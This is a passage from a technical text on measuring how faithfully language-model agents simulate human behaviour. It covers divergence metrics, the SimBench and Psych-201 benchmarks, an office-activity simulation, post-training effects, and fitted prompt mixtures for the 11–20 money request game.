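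*Entropy*, $-\sum_a Q(a)\ln Q(a)$, measures only how spread out the answers are. It is zero for an agent that always gives the same answer and highest for one that picks uniformly at random. The reversed agent in the table swaps the most and least popular answers yet has the same entropy as humans, so entropy can detect too little or too much variety but cannot establish a match.

Transcripts and other free-form behaviour have no short list of options to count. A researcher can instead train a *classifier*, a program that learns to tell real examples from simulated ones, and measure how often it is right on new examples. If half of the examples are simulated, the best possible classifier is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TVD})/2$. For single answers that is 75% against Model 1 and 55% against Model 2. Given ten answers from the same source, the classifier would identify Model 1 almost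 every time, because ten people would all answer A only about once in a thousand tries. The result therefore depends on how much data the classifier gets for each source, and also on which features it uses. A classifier that detects simulated customers by their perfect punctuation may be right every time without finding anything wrong with their decisions. If a classifier fails to tell real from simulated customers, it may just be a weak classifier.

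*Human judges* can notice that a reply is oddly formal or that a character has forgotten something. But they usually see one example at a time, and each of Model 1's answers is an ordinary human answer. They also rely on their own ideas of how people behave, and Liu and colleagues found that people expect others to be more rational than they are. Judges are therefore better at assessing whether a game character is believable than whether a simulated population is faithful.

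### What to compare a score with

In the SimBench formula, a uniform guess, which requires no knowledge, scores zero. The formula is undefined when people split evenly, because the denominator is then zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average of $\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)$ over all the questions in a dataset. If that average were 0.3, Model 1 would score −67 and Model 2 would score 67. Their order stays the same, but a uniform guess on this question would score 44, so zero means "no better than guessing" only for a dataset as a whole.

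In the benchmark, assistant models also state percentages, which tests whether they can forecast a population's answers. Agents that answer one at a time may not reproduce the forecast. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint between them and so stays finite. On the American survey, the JS divergence was 0.011 to 0.023 when the models stated percentages and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers.

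A uniform guess is easy to beat on any question where most people agree, so a score should also be compared with that of a simple statistical model. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics, fitted it to half of the respondents and tested it on others. It was 59% accurate on the American questions, the same as the best language model. On questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries, the table reached 39% and the language models 17% to 25% when they gave single answers. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 but none of the most recent ones. This comparison is fair for a researcher who already has human data to fit the table to, but nobody can build such a table for a population that hasn't been surveyed.

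People do not always repeat their own answers, so the upper reference point for a simulation should be human consistency rather than perfect prediction. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes digital twins, agents each built from one participant's earlier answers, that reached 87.7% of this human ceiling on Twin-2K-500, a dataset of about 2,000 people who answered some questions twice. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation, the twins reached 89.0% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, but predicting the average of everyone else's answers reached 92.6%.

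To test whether the twins captured anything individual, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question and compared what was left. When people answered again some four weeks later, about 61% of the variance in their deviations from the average persisted. The rest was noise, so no predictor could explain more than about 61% of the variance, and the twins explained 5.3%.

That ceiling applies to a solver, which predicts the stable part of each person's answer and leaves out the noise. A faithful copy of a person would vary from one occasion to the next as the person does. Its answers would correlate with the person's at about 0.61, as the person's own earlier answers do, and so would explain only about 37% of the variance ($0.61^2$). The twins are far below both figures.

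Agreement between different people is a useful reference too. In the three-answer example, two people picked at random agree 38% of the time, which is the accuracy of the perfect sampler. Two random groups of 100 from that population would also differ by chance, with an average TVD of about 0.08, so at that sample size Model 2's distance of 0.1 would be hard to tell from a perfect match. *Synthetic social data* (2025) used small human samples as a benchmark and found them more accurate than data from any of the six language models it tested. A researcher who is able to question a few dozen people should make the same comparison before relying on thousands of simulated ones.

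### A simulated week at the office

*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people over whole working days. Eleven cameras recorded 43 hours in a shared four-room office over one working week. The researchers and trained annotators labelled what each person was doing at each moment: using a computer, talking, eating, taking a break, using a phone, or being out of the room. Five of the 55 people who appeared were there enough to model, typically for about seven hours a day on four days.

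The researchers then simulated eight-hour days in a virtual copy of the office, with one agent for each of the five people. They used three language models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and compared six ways of guiding the agents' behaviour. One version got only a name and pronouns. Three others got a description of the person plus either habits the person had written down, habits inferred from the recordings, or two real days as examples. A statistical version chose each activity from the person's recorded frequencies, given the current activity and the time of day, and left the language model to plan the day and fill in the details. A hybrid combined those frequencies with the language model's own choices.

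The measures covered short sequences of activities, two-hour windows, and whole days, for each individual and for the group. The table gives four of the individual measures. The first two numerical columns show JS divergence from the real data, where lower is better. Day-to-day variation is the average JS divergence between one person's days, and should be close to its value in the real data.

| Version | Share of time | Next activity | Switches per day, against real | Day-to-day variation |
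|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns | 0.21 | 0.36 | −13.0 | 0.058 |
| Self-written habits | 0.24 | 0.35 | −10.8 | 0.043 |
| Inferred habits | 0.19 | 0.31 | −15.0 | 0.064 |
| Two example days | 0.22 | 0.33 | −13.4 | 0.044 |
| Statistical | 0.010 | 0.107 | +38.0 | 0.018 |
| Hybrid | 0.010 | 0.091 | +32.3 | 0.026 |
| Real people | – | – | 26.7 in total | 0.097 |

The statistical agents divided their time almost exactly as the real people did, but they changed activity about 65 times a day, compared with 27 for people, and their days were far too alike. A day of many short episodes drawn from the same frequencies tends to average out, which probably explains some of the similarity. The agents that used only the language model changed activity too rarely, and their days were also too alike, though less so. The best version depends on the use. The statistical agents might suit someone estimating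 how busy the meeting room will be, but they would be a poor choice for studying interruptions.

Averaging over the five people before comparing made the agents look better on all 13 measures that compared distributions. If one agent talks too much and another too little, their errors cancel in the average.

The close match on time use partly reflects the design, because the statistical agents used frequencies from the same days on which the researchers scored them. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they held out one day at a time. The statistical and hybrid agents' divergence on time use rose to between 0.071 and 0.075, compared with 0.28 to 0.30 for the others. Averaging the same person's other days gave 0.065, so the statistical and hybrid agents had little room to improve on this measure. On the number of switches, the person's other days were off by 5.8 on average,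 and the simulators were off by 16.8 to 32.5.

The data cover only five people from one office, so the numbers may not carry over to other workplaces. The recordings also show what people did but not why, and Cheng and colleagues caution that an agent matched to the recordings may not behave as people would if conditions changed. That is a serious limit for policy work, which usually uses simulations to predict the effects of a change.

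### Checks for a gamed measure

Once a developer tunes a simulator to any of these measures, that measure becomes a proxy objective. One check is to score the simulator on tasks left out of the tuning. Ahn and colleagues examined a language model that another team had fine-tuned on people's answers in 170 social science studies. The model explained 7.6% of the variance in individual deviations in those studies but only 0.7% in 40 held-out studies, where an untuned GPT-4o-mini explained 1.8%. A similar reversal occurred in the office study, where agents with inferred habits diverged less from real behaviour than the other three versions without statistical frequencies in 38 of 39 comparisons, but more in 31 of 39 in the held-out test.

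The held-out tasks should differ from the tuning data in the same way that the intended use will. The office test held out days, so it cannot show how well the method would work for new people.

Another check is to use a second measure that nobody optimised. Further training of GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%. On the same questions, however, Ahn and colleagues found that the correlation with the average human answers fell from 0.77 to 0.59, and that the predictions captured less than half as much of how individuals differ on particular questions as they had before. Some of the second loss may come from the wider spread itself, since random variation lowers a correlation, but that would not explain the worse match to the averages. A drop in accuracy on single answers would be weaker evidence of harm, because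 *Mind the Gaps* notes that a better match to the distribution can reduce it. In the three-answer example, a perfect sampler is less accurate than Model 1.

Tests of variety need an upper limit as well as a lower one. Simulated answers usually vary too little, so a developer may add randomness, and even uniformly random answers would pass a test that has only a lower limit. Repeated samples of real people can supply both limits. Variety can also be in the wrong place. The statistical office agents had too much variety within each day and too little between days. Because errors can go in either direction, signed and unsigned errors are both worth reporting. The agents with self-written habits made 10.8 too few switches a day on average, but the average size of the error was 15.2, because some of them switched too often.

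## Choosing a model: base, assistant and reasoning models against human data

Most developers build their simulators on assistant models, because assistants follow instructions and companies sell easy access to them. The argument about rewards suggests that base models should be more faithful, since post-training moves a model away from the distribution of human text. Two large benchmarks seem to disagree on this. In one, base models almost always beat their post-trained versions, but in the other, post-trained models get all the top scores.

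### Predicting what one person does next

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of records from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, everything the person saw and every response. In one example, the participant has to press one key if a word exists in English and another if it doesn't. The participant correctly rejects "bunkpunk" but also rejects "seaplane", the kind of mistake a faithful model has to allow for.

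Binz and colleagues gave each model the transcripts and recorded the probability it assigned to each response the person made. They scored the models by log loss, averaged over the responses of participants set aside for testing, so lower is better. The best model was Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-72B (72 billion parameters), with an average loss of 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for the person's response.

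They then compared base models from three open families (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3) with versions post-trained to follow instructions, to reason or to process images. They report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Instruction-tuned models were worse than their base models by 0.11 on average, reasoning models by 0.14 and vision models by 0.07.

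These effects are small, since psychologists usually count even a *d* of 0.2 as small. If the losses were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.14 would mean that a random loss from the reasoning model was higher than a random loss from the base model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. But the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The values are also small partly because some responses are hard for any model to predict, and this variation increases the standard deviation that *d* is divided by. So *d* does not tell a researcher how far off the results of a simulated study would be.

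The gap for instruction-tuned models has grown with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-training now removes more of what the base model had learned, but new assistants may still predict people at least as well as old ones did, because the base models improved over the same period.

Post-training weakened models' ability to simulate human behaviour in every area of psychology that Binz and colleagues examined, but by different amounts. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports average effects of 0.18 for experiments on language processing, 0.12 for reasoning problems and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language experiments because they are models of human language, and that training for correct reasoning overwrites the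 shortcuts and biases people reason with.

Post-training changes which response a model gives the highest probability, and raising the temperature cannot undo that. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell after post-training in experiments with a fixed set of options. Overconfidence may also contribute to the poorer match with human data, but it would not reduce accuracy by itself, because an overconfident model would still pick the most common human response as often as the base model does. The prompt format does not explain the results either. The main results use plain transcripts, and the assistants did even worse when the researchers put the transcripts in the assistants' usual chat format.

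Binz and colleagues also added facts about the participant before the transcript, such as age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. This made practically no difference to the prediction of individual responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. It did not help even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. This may be partly because the transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which probably predict their play better than their age does. The result is therefore weaker evidence about simulations that start with only a description of the person.

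Post-training can also improve predictions when it trains a model to imitate people. Centaur, a model trained on records of psychology experiments, predicted behaviour in experiments outside its training data better than its base model did (*d* = 0.28).

### Predicting how a group answers

SimBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, measures how well a model predicts the distribution of a group's answers. A uniform guess scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100. Its 20 datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models in 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.80, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with 34.55 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 34.52. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.90, and ten models scored below zero.

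Larger models did better. Within a family, each doubling of the number of parameters added roughly the same number of points to the score. Instruction tuning generally helped models with more than about 10 billion parameters, but it could badly hurt small ones. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, for example, scored −21.36.

The average combines gains from instruction tuning on questions where people largely agree with losses on questions that divide them. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by the entropy of people's answers, as a share of the maximum possible. Instruction tuning added up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as entropy rose and became a loss above about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The earlier example, with its 50/30/20 split, has an entropy of 0.94,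 so a base model would probably do better on it. The gain falls almost linearly with entropy (correlation −0.942), but this describes averages over groups of questions, and single questions will scatter more.

According to a statistical decomposition, instruction tuning lowered the score by 1.74 points by making the models' answers less spread out, and raised it by 6.46 points in other ways, probably because the models followed the instructions better.

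Scores also varied by topic. The top models did best on surveys of opinions and attitudes, and worse at predicting choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. They often did worse than a uniform guess on Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracies and ratings of jokes. Particular groups were harder to predict than the population as a whole. Specifying gender lowered scores by 1.24 points on average and specifying religious practice lowered them by 9.91, although Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differed a lot.

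Performance and fidelity can also rise together. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. This is plausible, because predicting the opinions of Slovak women, for example, takes knowledge of the world more than skill at algebra. With so few models, though, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and −0.34 to 0.89 for mathematics), so the data cannot firmly establish that the correlation with MMLU-Pro is higher. That correlation may also arise because knowledge and fidelity both increase with model size.

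The models in this ranking date from 2025 or earlier, and the scores available for 2026 models come from other benchmarks. *MIMESIS* (October 2026) uses SOUL, an index of 23 datasets on conversation, social simulation, cognition, role play and judgement. Claude Opus 5 scored 64.9, and a 9-billion-parameter model trained to simulate users scored 65.7. These scores cannot be compared with SimBench's 40.80. SOUL also mixes performance with fidelity, because it includes tests with correct answers, such as puzzles about what one character believes another believes. *OdysSim* (June 2026) reports scores in the same five categories. On one of its conversation datasets, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 72.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.7, GPT-5.5 65.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 57.6, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano scored 52.5 and 48.9.

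Larger models do not always simulate people better. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (February 2026) scored simulated computer users on its own scale. GPT-4.1 came last with 50.36, ten points behind the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini, and the small Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite came first with 63.63. Newer models were only slightly better than older ones. Only 13 points separated the best model from the worst, so a developer simulating these attitudes would lose little by choosing a cheap model.

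### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The base model Qwen2.5-72B performed best of all the models on Psych-201 but scored 13.34 on SimBench, less than half its instruction-tuned version's 27.61.

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers obtained the predictions. Binz and colleagues read the probabilities of the next token from every model. Hu and colleagues did this only for base models and asked the assistants to state percentages, because their tests showed that assistants do much better that way. An invented example with the 50/30/20 question shows how the ranking can turn round:

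| Prediction | A/B/C (%) | SimBench formula | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, stated percentages | 45/35/20 | 70 | 1.04 |
| Base model, token probabilities | 40/35/25 | 40 | 1.05 |
| Assistant, token probabilities | 90/8/2 | −140 | 1.59 |

SimBench compares the first two rows and finds that the assistant does better, while Psych-201 compares the last two and finds that the base model does. Both results can be true of the same pair of models. The assistant in this example forecasts the answers well but does not reproduce its forecast when it answers one at a time, a gap that Chen and colleagues measured.

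The benchmarks also differ in what the model has to predict. Each SimBench question stands alone, and the model predicts how a group will answer it. In Psych-201, the model reads one person's earlier responses and predicts the next one. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, provide evidence that this difference matters even when researchers read token probabilities from every model. They tested 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated two-player games. After they excluded pairs in which neither model predicted people reasonably well, or in which either model put too little probability on the valid answers, the base model predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

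In games that people play only once, the post-trained model instead won 57 of 71 comparisons. It also won 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. The same pattern appeared within individual bargaining games, where the post-trained models won by 61 to 32 in the first round, but the base models won by 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues think post-training teaches a model how people ought to behave. In one-shot games, people come fairly close to the textbook solution, and post-trained models came closer to it than base models did. Over many rounds, people retaliate, bluff and return favours, which human raters are less likely to approve of in an assistant. Another possible explanation is that a record of many rounds gives a base model a pattern to continue, which is what pretraining taught it to do. The experiment cannot separate the two.

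The differences here were much larger than a *d* of 0.1 might suggest. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation with human decisions was typically higher by 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation, but only by 0.11 in the repeated two-player games. Oddly, Binz and colleagues found the least harm in economic games. Psych-201 includes one-shot games as well as repeated ones, which may explain some of this discrepancy. Correlation and log loss also measure different things. The people in Shapira and colleagues' data played against language models, mostly without knowing it, so the results may not fully apply to talks between people.

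### What reasoning changes

Liu and colleagues asked models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles people would take. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the expected-value rule, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. Without written reasoning, the correlation was 0.28, but the predictions were still not humanlike. An analysis of GPT-4-Turbo's answers suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

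For three of the four models tested both ways, reasoning raised both the correlation with human choices and the squared error. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.64, and its error from 0.137 to 0.160. The error probably rose because the models gave the same answer every time after reasoning. If 70% of people choose a gamble, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.09, while an uninformed prediction of 50% has an error of 0.04. So reasoning helped the models predict which gamble was more popular, but not how popular it was. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

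On SimBench, extra reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could use 4,000 tokens to reason, and OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 at a higher effort setting. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score from 34.55 to 33.11.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on which reasoning does make models more like people. The player has four buttons that each show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and then names the biased button. Forty-six people played 100 games each and chose correctly in about 61% of them, compared with 67.8% for the best possible strategy.

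Guiomar and colleagues divided the shortfall into the loss from pressing uninformative buttons and the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion from the colours seen. The table gives both in percentage points of success. The figures for low effort follow from the average improvements they report for eight models.

| Player | Lost through choice of buttons | Lost through wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|
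| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models, low reasoning effort | about 8.1 | about 13.8 |
| Models, high reasoning effort | 5.1 | 2.9 |

With more reasoning, both numbers moved closer to the human ones. Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model of decision-making to each player. Reasoning made the language models weigh early and late evidence more equally, act on it more decisively and repeat their last choice less. All three changes brought them closer to people.

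This is evidence that reasoning can increase fidelity, partly because people are good at the task, so a model that improves at it also becomes more like them at first. The table shows that this stops at high effort, where the models drew fewer wrong conclusions than people did but still chose worse buttons. Their overall success rate was almost the same as people's, so a researcher who compared only success rates would have missed that the models and the people failed for different reasons.

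The finding does not contradict Psych-201, because Guiomar and colleagues compared average losses and fitted parameters, while Binz and colleagues measured the probability of each person's next response. Guiomar's participants were also competing in a live event and probably tried harder than people filling in a survey. Imitation training did not guarantee a match either, since Centaur performed close to chance at the button task.

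### Where the variety goes

Even if reasoning makes a model's answers more uniform, switching it off may not bring the variety back. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on Olmo 3, a family whose developers have published the model at every stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Suppressing the written reasoning lowered accuracy on hard tasks but did not restore the variety.

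They also measured at which training stage the variety disappeared. Olmo 3 has a Think version that reasons, an Instruct version that answers directly, and several RL-Zero versions whose only post-training is reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. Preference training means learning from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
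|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss happened while the models were learning to imitate examples, before reinforcement learning, although the low-offer example suggests that reinforcement learning was the main cause. The Think version learned from 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Log loss rewards matching the training data, so a model trained on narrow data becomes narrow. The Instruct version learned from more varied sources and lost less at this stage, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because its developers started from the partly trained Think version.

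This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless in general, because the rewards in these runs were mostly for answers that a program can check, not for answers that human raters like. The RL-Zero versions, though more varied, also solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

On prompts for short stories, Think used a far wider range of words and phrases than the base model, but its stories differed 63% less in meaning. On PRISM, a dataset of questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of the variety in meaning, well above its average loss. A developer who skims a few hundred simulated interviews could easily mistake varied phrasing for varied opinions.

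On one set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attribute over 90% of the loss to the removal of incorrect solutions. This helps a model meant to solve problems, but a simulated student needs to make mistakes. However, the base model's mistakes may not match those of students, and none of these measurements compares the models with people. The study covers only the versions with 7 billion parameters.

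### Matching the model to the target

For predicting how a population will answer a single question, the SimBench results favour a large assistant model that states percentages. A base model's probabilities are also worth checking for yes-or-no questions on which people split more evenly than about three to one. The developer will not usually know the split in advance, but earlier surveys on similar topics can suggest it.

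A base model is the better first candidate for simulating one person's choices over many rounds, if the choices come from a short fixed list and the developer can supply the history as a transcript. The transcript's format matters a great deal. Shapira and colleagues ended each transcript with an unfinished line of structured data that the model had to complete with a decision. When they used a looser ending instead, the probability the model assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to under 10%.

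Open-ended conversation usually requires an assistant model or a model trained for simulation, because the model has to stay in its role and follow instructions. The simulated people will then probably vary too little in what they want and believe.

Reasoning effort is a setting to tune against human data. There is little reason to raise it when simulating opinions. On tasks where people succeed by thinking, the developer can raise it until the agent succeeds as often as people do, then check whether the agent also fails in the same ways.

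Companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, and even Alibaba has not released large base models for the latest generations of Qwen. Researchers must therefore often choose between a strong assistant and an older or smaller base model. The average harm from post-training in Psych-201 is small enough that an assistant's greater size and knowledge could outweigh it. Testing both models on a few dozen real human responses, in the format the simulation will use, is a better guide than either ranking.

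## Prompting a model to answer as people do

The easiest way to change a chosen model's behaviour is to change its prompt. Two research teams have tested how much prompting can change behaviour in the 11–20 money request game, which the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they asked for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

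Asking for 20 guarantees the most money. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. In the level-k models described earlier, each shekel below 20 represents one more step of reasoning.

The table shows what Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students asked for, the game's equilibrium, and what each request would earn on average against those students.

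| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (%) | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Average earnings | 11–14.2 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |

In equilibrium, every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average. A request for 15, for example, earns 15 plus a 25% chance of the bonus. The students mostly chose 17 or 18. A solver given the distribution of their choices would always request 17 and average 23 shekels, compared with about 20.3 for the students. However, it would match only a third of their choices.

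### What models do without help

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play the game 1,000 times each. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time, and Claude 3 Sonnet asked for 20 almost every time. GPT-3.5 varied its answers, but they averaged 15.5, well below the students' usual choices. The JS divergence between the models' answers and the students' ranged from 0.39 for Llama 3 8B to 0.56 for Claude 3 Sonnet, out of a maximum of 0.69.

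GPT-4's strategy of always asking for 19 earns an average of 20.2 shekels against the students. That is about what the students earned themselves and less than the 23 available, so GPT-4's mismatch with them does not come from playing too well. A researcher who compared only average earnings would have concluded that GPT-4 played like a student.

Some models had misread the rules. GPT-3.5 explained a request for 12 by stating that the resulting 32 shekels was the most it could get. Claude 3 Opus sometimes gave fairness to the other player as its reason for requesting 20. Such explanations are weak evidence of what produced a choice, though. GPT-4 explained its choice of 19 as a way to avoid losses, but it still chose 19 in a version of the game where the cost of going lower was the same for every number.

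Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game partly because it is less famous than the two-thirds guessing game. When asked to recite the instructions, the models were right 75% to 100% of the time for the guessing game and almost never for the 11–20 game. A humanlike result on a famous experiment may therefore reflect memory of published findings, which would not help predict the result of a new experiment.

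Small changes to the prompt either had no effect or had effects that were hard to predict. GPT-4 still chose 19 when Gao and colleagues told it to play as a human, play rationally or think step by step, or told it that the answer mattered to their career. It switched to 20 when they prompted it in Chinese. GPT-3.5's divergence from the students was 0.42 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.62 in Spanish, although the rules were the same each time. When the prompt included three worked examples, the models mostly gave answers close to those examples.

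*Persona prompts*, which describe the person the model should imitate, did not help either. Gao and colleagues collected answers from 143 Americans and gave the models each person's age, income, religion and other details, but the simulated answers became no more varied. Binz and colleagues also found no effect from including facts about participants.

Even an unchanged prompt may not give stable results. Claude 3 Sonnet's answer was almost always 20 in April 2024 and almost always 19 in October. All these models are now old, and current ones may well play differently.

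### Fitting a mixture of prompts

Manning and Horton's *General Social Agents* (2026) matched the students' choices much more closely by giving different agents different prompts. Without special instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 games. Its KL divergence from the students was 2.7, in the direction that penalises a model for leaving out choices people make.

Manning and Horton started by writing ten prompts based on the theory that the game was designed to test. One told the agent, "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." Others covered different ranges of reasoning depth, and one described an agent that picked randomly among the lower numbers. Each agent reasoned about the game and then gave its answer in a separate step. They collected 100 answers per prompt, giving ten simulated distributions.

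Next they looked for the mixture of prompts that came closest to the students. If $P$ is the human distribution and $\hat P_i$ is the distribution that prompt $i$ produces, the task is to choose weights $w_i$ that minimise

$$d\Big(P,\ \sum_i w_i \hat P_i\Big),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1,$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance. If one prompt always produced 19 and another produced 17 and 18 equally often, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give 20% for 19 and 40% for each of the others. A population of agents can therefore vary even if each prompt produces narrow behaviour.

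The best mixture gave 47% of the weight to the prompt for one to three steps of reasoning, 34% to a prompt for zero to five steps, and 11% to a prompt for random low numbers. Two other prompts shared the rest. Five prompts got no weight, including one that told the agent it was *Homo economicus*. A population of 1,000 agents drawn with these weights had a KL divergence of 0.3 from the students, 89% lower than before.

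This improvement is weak evidence on its own, because ten adjustable weights can closely fit a distribution over ten numbers. Manning and Horton demonstrated the problem with ten prompts of the form "You always pick N", one for each number from 11 to 20. With the right weights, these prompts reproduce the distribution of the students' answers with zero divergence, even though they contain no information about how the game works.

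The real test was on two variants that Arad and Rubinstein had also run with students. In the *cycle* version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the *costless* version, any number below 20 guarantees 17 shekels, so there is no extra cost to going lower. In both versions, the most common human choice was 19. Manning and Horton kept the weights from the basic game and got these KL divergences from the students' answers:

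| Game | GPT-4o without instructions | Fitted mixture | Students' answers to the basic game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (used for fitting) | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Costless | 0.93 | 0.15 | 1.26 |
| Cycle | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the result of reusing the original human data, which is all the "You always pick N" agents can do. On the new versions, this did worse than GPT-4o with no instructions. The fitted mixture adapted to the changed rules. Its divergence of 0.15 on the costless game is fairly close to the roughly 0.08 that chance alone would produce with only 53 students.

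Prompts unrelated to strategic reasoning already failed on the game used to fit them. When the candidates were historical figures, the best mixture was 89% Julius Caesar and had a divergence of 2.16. The best Myers-Briggs personality type had a divergence of 2.36. Changing the weights cannot produce varied answers if nearly every prompt leads the model to answer 19.

### New players and new games

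The results for the two variants were already published, so Manning and Horton could have had them in mind when they wrote the prompts. Their next test ruled this out. They designed four new games, three with numbers from 1 to 10 and one from 1 to 7, preregistered their plan and ran all the agents before collecting answers from 955 people. The mixture's divergence was 53% to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without instructions. In two of the games, the mixture also predicted the new participants' answers better than Arad and Rubinstein's student data did.

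Finally, they defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for earning it, including whether both players could win it or only one. They sampled 1,500 games at random and analysed 1,490, played by 4,249 people, about three per game. Because the games were a random sample, the average result applies to the whole family, including games that nobody has played. The precision of this average depends mainly on the number of games, so three players per game are enough.

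Manning and Horton compared the probabilities that different predictors gave to people's actual choices. They mixed most of the predictions with 20% random play to avoid infinite penalties. By geometric mean, the fitted mixture gave people's choices 1.54 times the probability that uninstructed GPT-4o did, 1.48 times the probability that a cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.38 times the probability that the equilibrium did.

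However, the mixture gave people's choices only 1.22 times the probability that a uniform guess did. Dividing the ratios shows that uninstructed GPT-4o gave those choices only about 0.79 times the probability that a uniform guess did, and that the cognitive hierarchy model and the equilibrium also did worse than guessing. Part of the mixture's advantage may therefore come from spreading its predictions more widely. The mixture also had some predictive accuracy, since 24% of people made the choice it rated most likely, while a random guess would be right about 9% of the time. But a 22% gain over a uniform guess is a modest basis for replacing an experiment.

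### Temperature, risk and examples of human play

Fitting a mixture requires human data and a relevant theory, so developers often try simpler adjustments first. Temperature is the easiest to change, but it made little difference in these experiments. Gao and colleagues got about the same results at 0.5 and 1. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) found in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* that simulated sellers set very similar prices at four temperatures from 0 to 1.

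Those sellers took part in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The seller sets a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept, and if the reserve lies between the top two bids, the winner pays the reserve. Forty people had each played 60 rounds as sellers, and Feng and colleagues gave each simulated seller the demographic profile of one of them. The table compares the people with GPT-4o. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov* (KS) distance in the last column is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1.

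| Seller | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Items sold | Profit per round | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 76% | 32.8 | – |
| GPT-4o, no extra instructions | 16.1 | 11.7 | 94% | 33.0 | 0.41 |
| Told to avoid risk | 20.7 | 7.3 | 63% | 31.9 | 0.42 |
| Told to seek risk | 81.6 | 15.0 | 8% | 5.8 | 0.84 |
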